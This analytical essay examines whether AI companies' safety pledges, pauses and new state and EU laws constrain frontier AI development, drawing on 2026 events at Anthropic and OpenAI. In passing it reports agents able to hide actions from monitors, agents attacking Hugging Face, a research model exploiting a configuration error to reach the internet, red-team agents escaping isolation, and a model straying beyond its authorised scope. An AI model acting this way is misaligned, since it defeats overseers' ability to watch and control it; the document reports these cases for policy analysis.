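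People with access to a company's systems can find weaknesses that scoring its public documents would miss. In a 2026 pilot review inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Promises that are expensive to keep

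Outsiders learn more from a kept promise when the company has to give something up to keep it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is serious about safety. If 95% of serious companies and 90% of the others would publish a test report, seeing one would raise her estimate to only 51%. If 40% of serious companies and 5% of the others would stop training a valuable model, seeing a company do so would raise her estimate to 89%.

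Anthropic promised in its original policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy. Under the new one, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

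Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses over a fixed trigger, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company replaced the pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps and risk reports, and to have the reports reviewed externally.

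Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

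Competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made its pledge, and a promise that lasts only until rivals move faster gives no protection when people need it most. If every company promises to stop unless a rival carries on, they can all carry on by pointing to one another. Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would achieve little.

An auditor should treat Anthropic as having changed this promise rather than broken it, and should judge each model by the version in force at the time. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks and have no exception for competitors. If the company ever relied on its new exception for a model above its own thresholds, it would probably break its Seoul promise.

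OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI later presented the pause as an example of keeping its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough.

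OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the monitors find something suspicious, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A reviewer could use these figures to test the time condition, whereas a promise of "robust monitoring" provides no figures to use.

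A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. This suggests that it used the pause for safety work. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and it didn't announce that it had resumed until 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, which had reported other weaknesses the day before, had not verified the fixes.

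Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of these cases, this comes closest to the Seoul promise. An auditor would need the test results and the threshold that OpenAI applied to confirm that the company kept the promise.

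Sceptics can reply that the pauses were short and came after major embarrassments. If 90% of serious companies and 60% of the others would have paused after their agents had broken into another company, the August pause raises the auditor's estimate of the probability that the company is serious only from 50% to 60%. A company that held back a model because of a test result, before anything had gone wrong, would give much better evidence.

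### Anthropic's pause on releases

On 19 October, Anthropic published a roadmap with plans for a policy framework, due by 15 January 2027, on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). As with the Seoul deadline, it will be easy to check whether Anthropic meets that date.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the announcement in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A pause in general release is narrower, because a company can keep training a model and using it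 internally. Unreleased models can also do harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never released.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause in AI research and a serious attempt at an international agreement. Amodei believes that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how close researchers are to being able to control very capable systems, and auditing promises can't settle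 that question.

Anthropic held back new models nine months after it had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. A written pledge is evidently a poor guide to what a company will do, since a company may break its pledge or show restraint without one. A pledge is still worth having, because a company that pauses without one can resume without explaining why.

### Whether principles change anything without enforcement

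The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers had borrowed their principles from medical ethics without the institutions that make them work. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have long-standing professional norms, tested ways to apply them, and regulators who can end a career. AI developers had no real equivalent of these. Luke Munn was harsher in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling the principles meaningless because anyone can interpret them to suit themselves, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them.

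Eight companies missed the Seoul deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it. Even where companies did what they had promised, the promise may not have been the reason. All 16 companies in the study of the White House commitments described what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to know how the same companies would have behaved without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report within about six months what they did for each commitment.

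Defenders of soft law argue that it moves faster than legislation. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and was working with some by the end of November. New York's legislature passed its law on frontier AI in June 2025, and the law takes effect 18 months later. Speed is an advantage when models change every few months, but companies can drop a promise just as quickly.

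Soft law also sets expectations. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, after which those companies took more interest in those practices. He has an obvious reason to believe this story, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't need a regulator. Published pledges also give critics a standard to judge companies by. Critics could describe Anthropic's new policy as a retreat only because the company had made the pause pledge.

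The third reply is that non-binding commitments become binding law. Mowshowitz, although critical of Anthropic, credits its policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York then put part of this idea into statutes, which require companies to publish a framework but let each company decide what would make it stop.

### Laws that add reports, audits and penalties

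| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it adds to a voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | A duty to publish a framework and follow it, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration already open | Incident reports within 72 hours, regular summaries of catastrophic risk, and fines |
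| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties to California's, plus independent audits of compliance |
| AI Act, European Union, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 under the Act's timetable | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three American laws. New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the state's law on 17 November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

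New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's, but both deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so neither penalises a company for noticing late. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, ten days after the first break-in. If the attack had counted as a critical incident under both laws, and the deadlines had run from the alarm, OpenAI would have had until 22 July to tell New York and until 3 August to tell California.

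New York also requires developers to submit a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries cover the period before release, when the July agents escaped. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A hospital program that sends a few heart patients to the slow queue every month would be far below that limit, so the law does not help check most ordinary promises of reliability.

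Fines in New York go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If delaying a new model by a month would cost its developer $100 million, a $3 million fine is cheaper than waiting. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so waiting would be cheaper. The American fines may still have some effect, because a company publicly found to have lied about safety could lose customers and face lawsuits. New York's Attorney General can sue over false statements as well as missing reports, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

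Illinois addresses the main weakness of the published checks by requiring outsiders to examine whether a company complies. But, as with the White House accord, a company that writes its own framework can pass more easily by keeping it vague. Penalties add to the incentive to be vague, because each specific promise is another the company could be fined for breaking. Legislators could counter this by setting minimum content for the frameworks, such as a numerical threshold for each severe risk and a named person who can stop a release. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks that companies submit.

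These state laws may also not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Amodei has called for federal legislation that goes further than the state laws, with compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

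New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is considering an addition that would require developers to be able to isolate or shut down an advanced model that acts out of control. The legislature would then have to decide how quickly the shutdown must work and who tests it.
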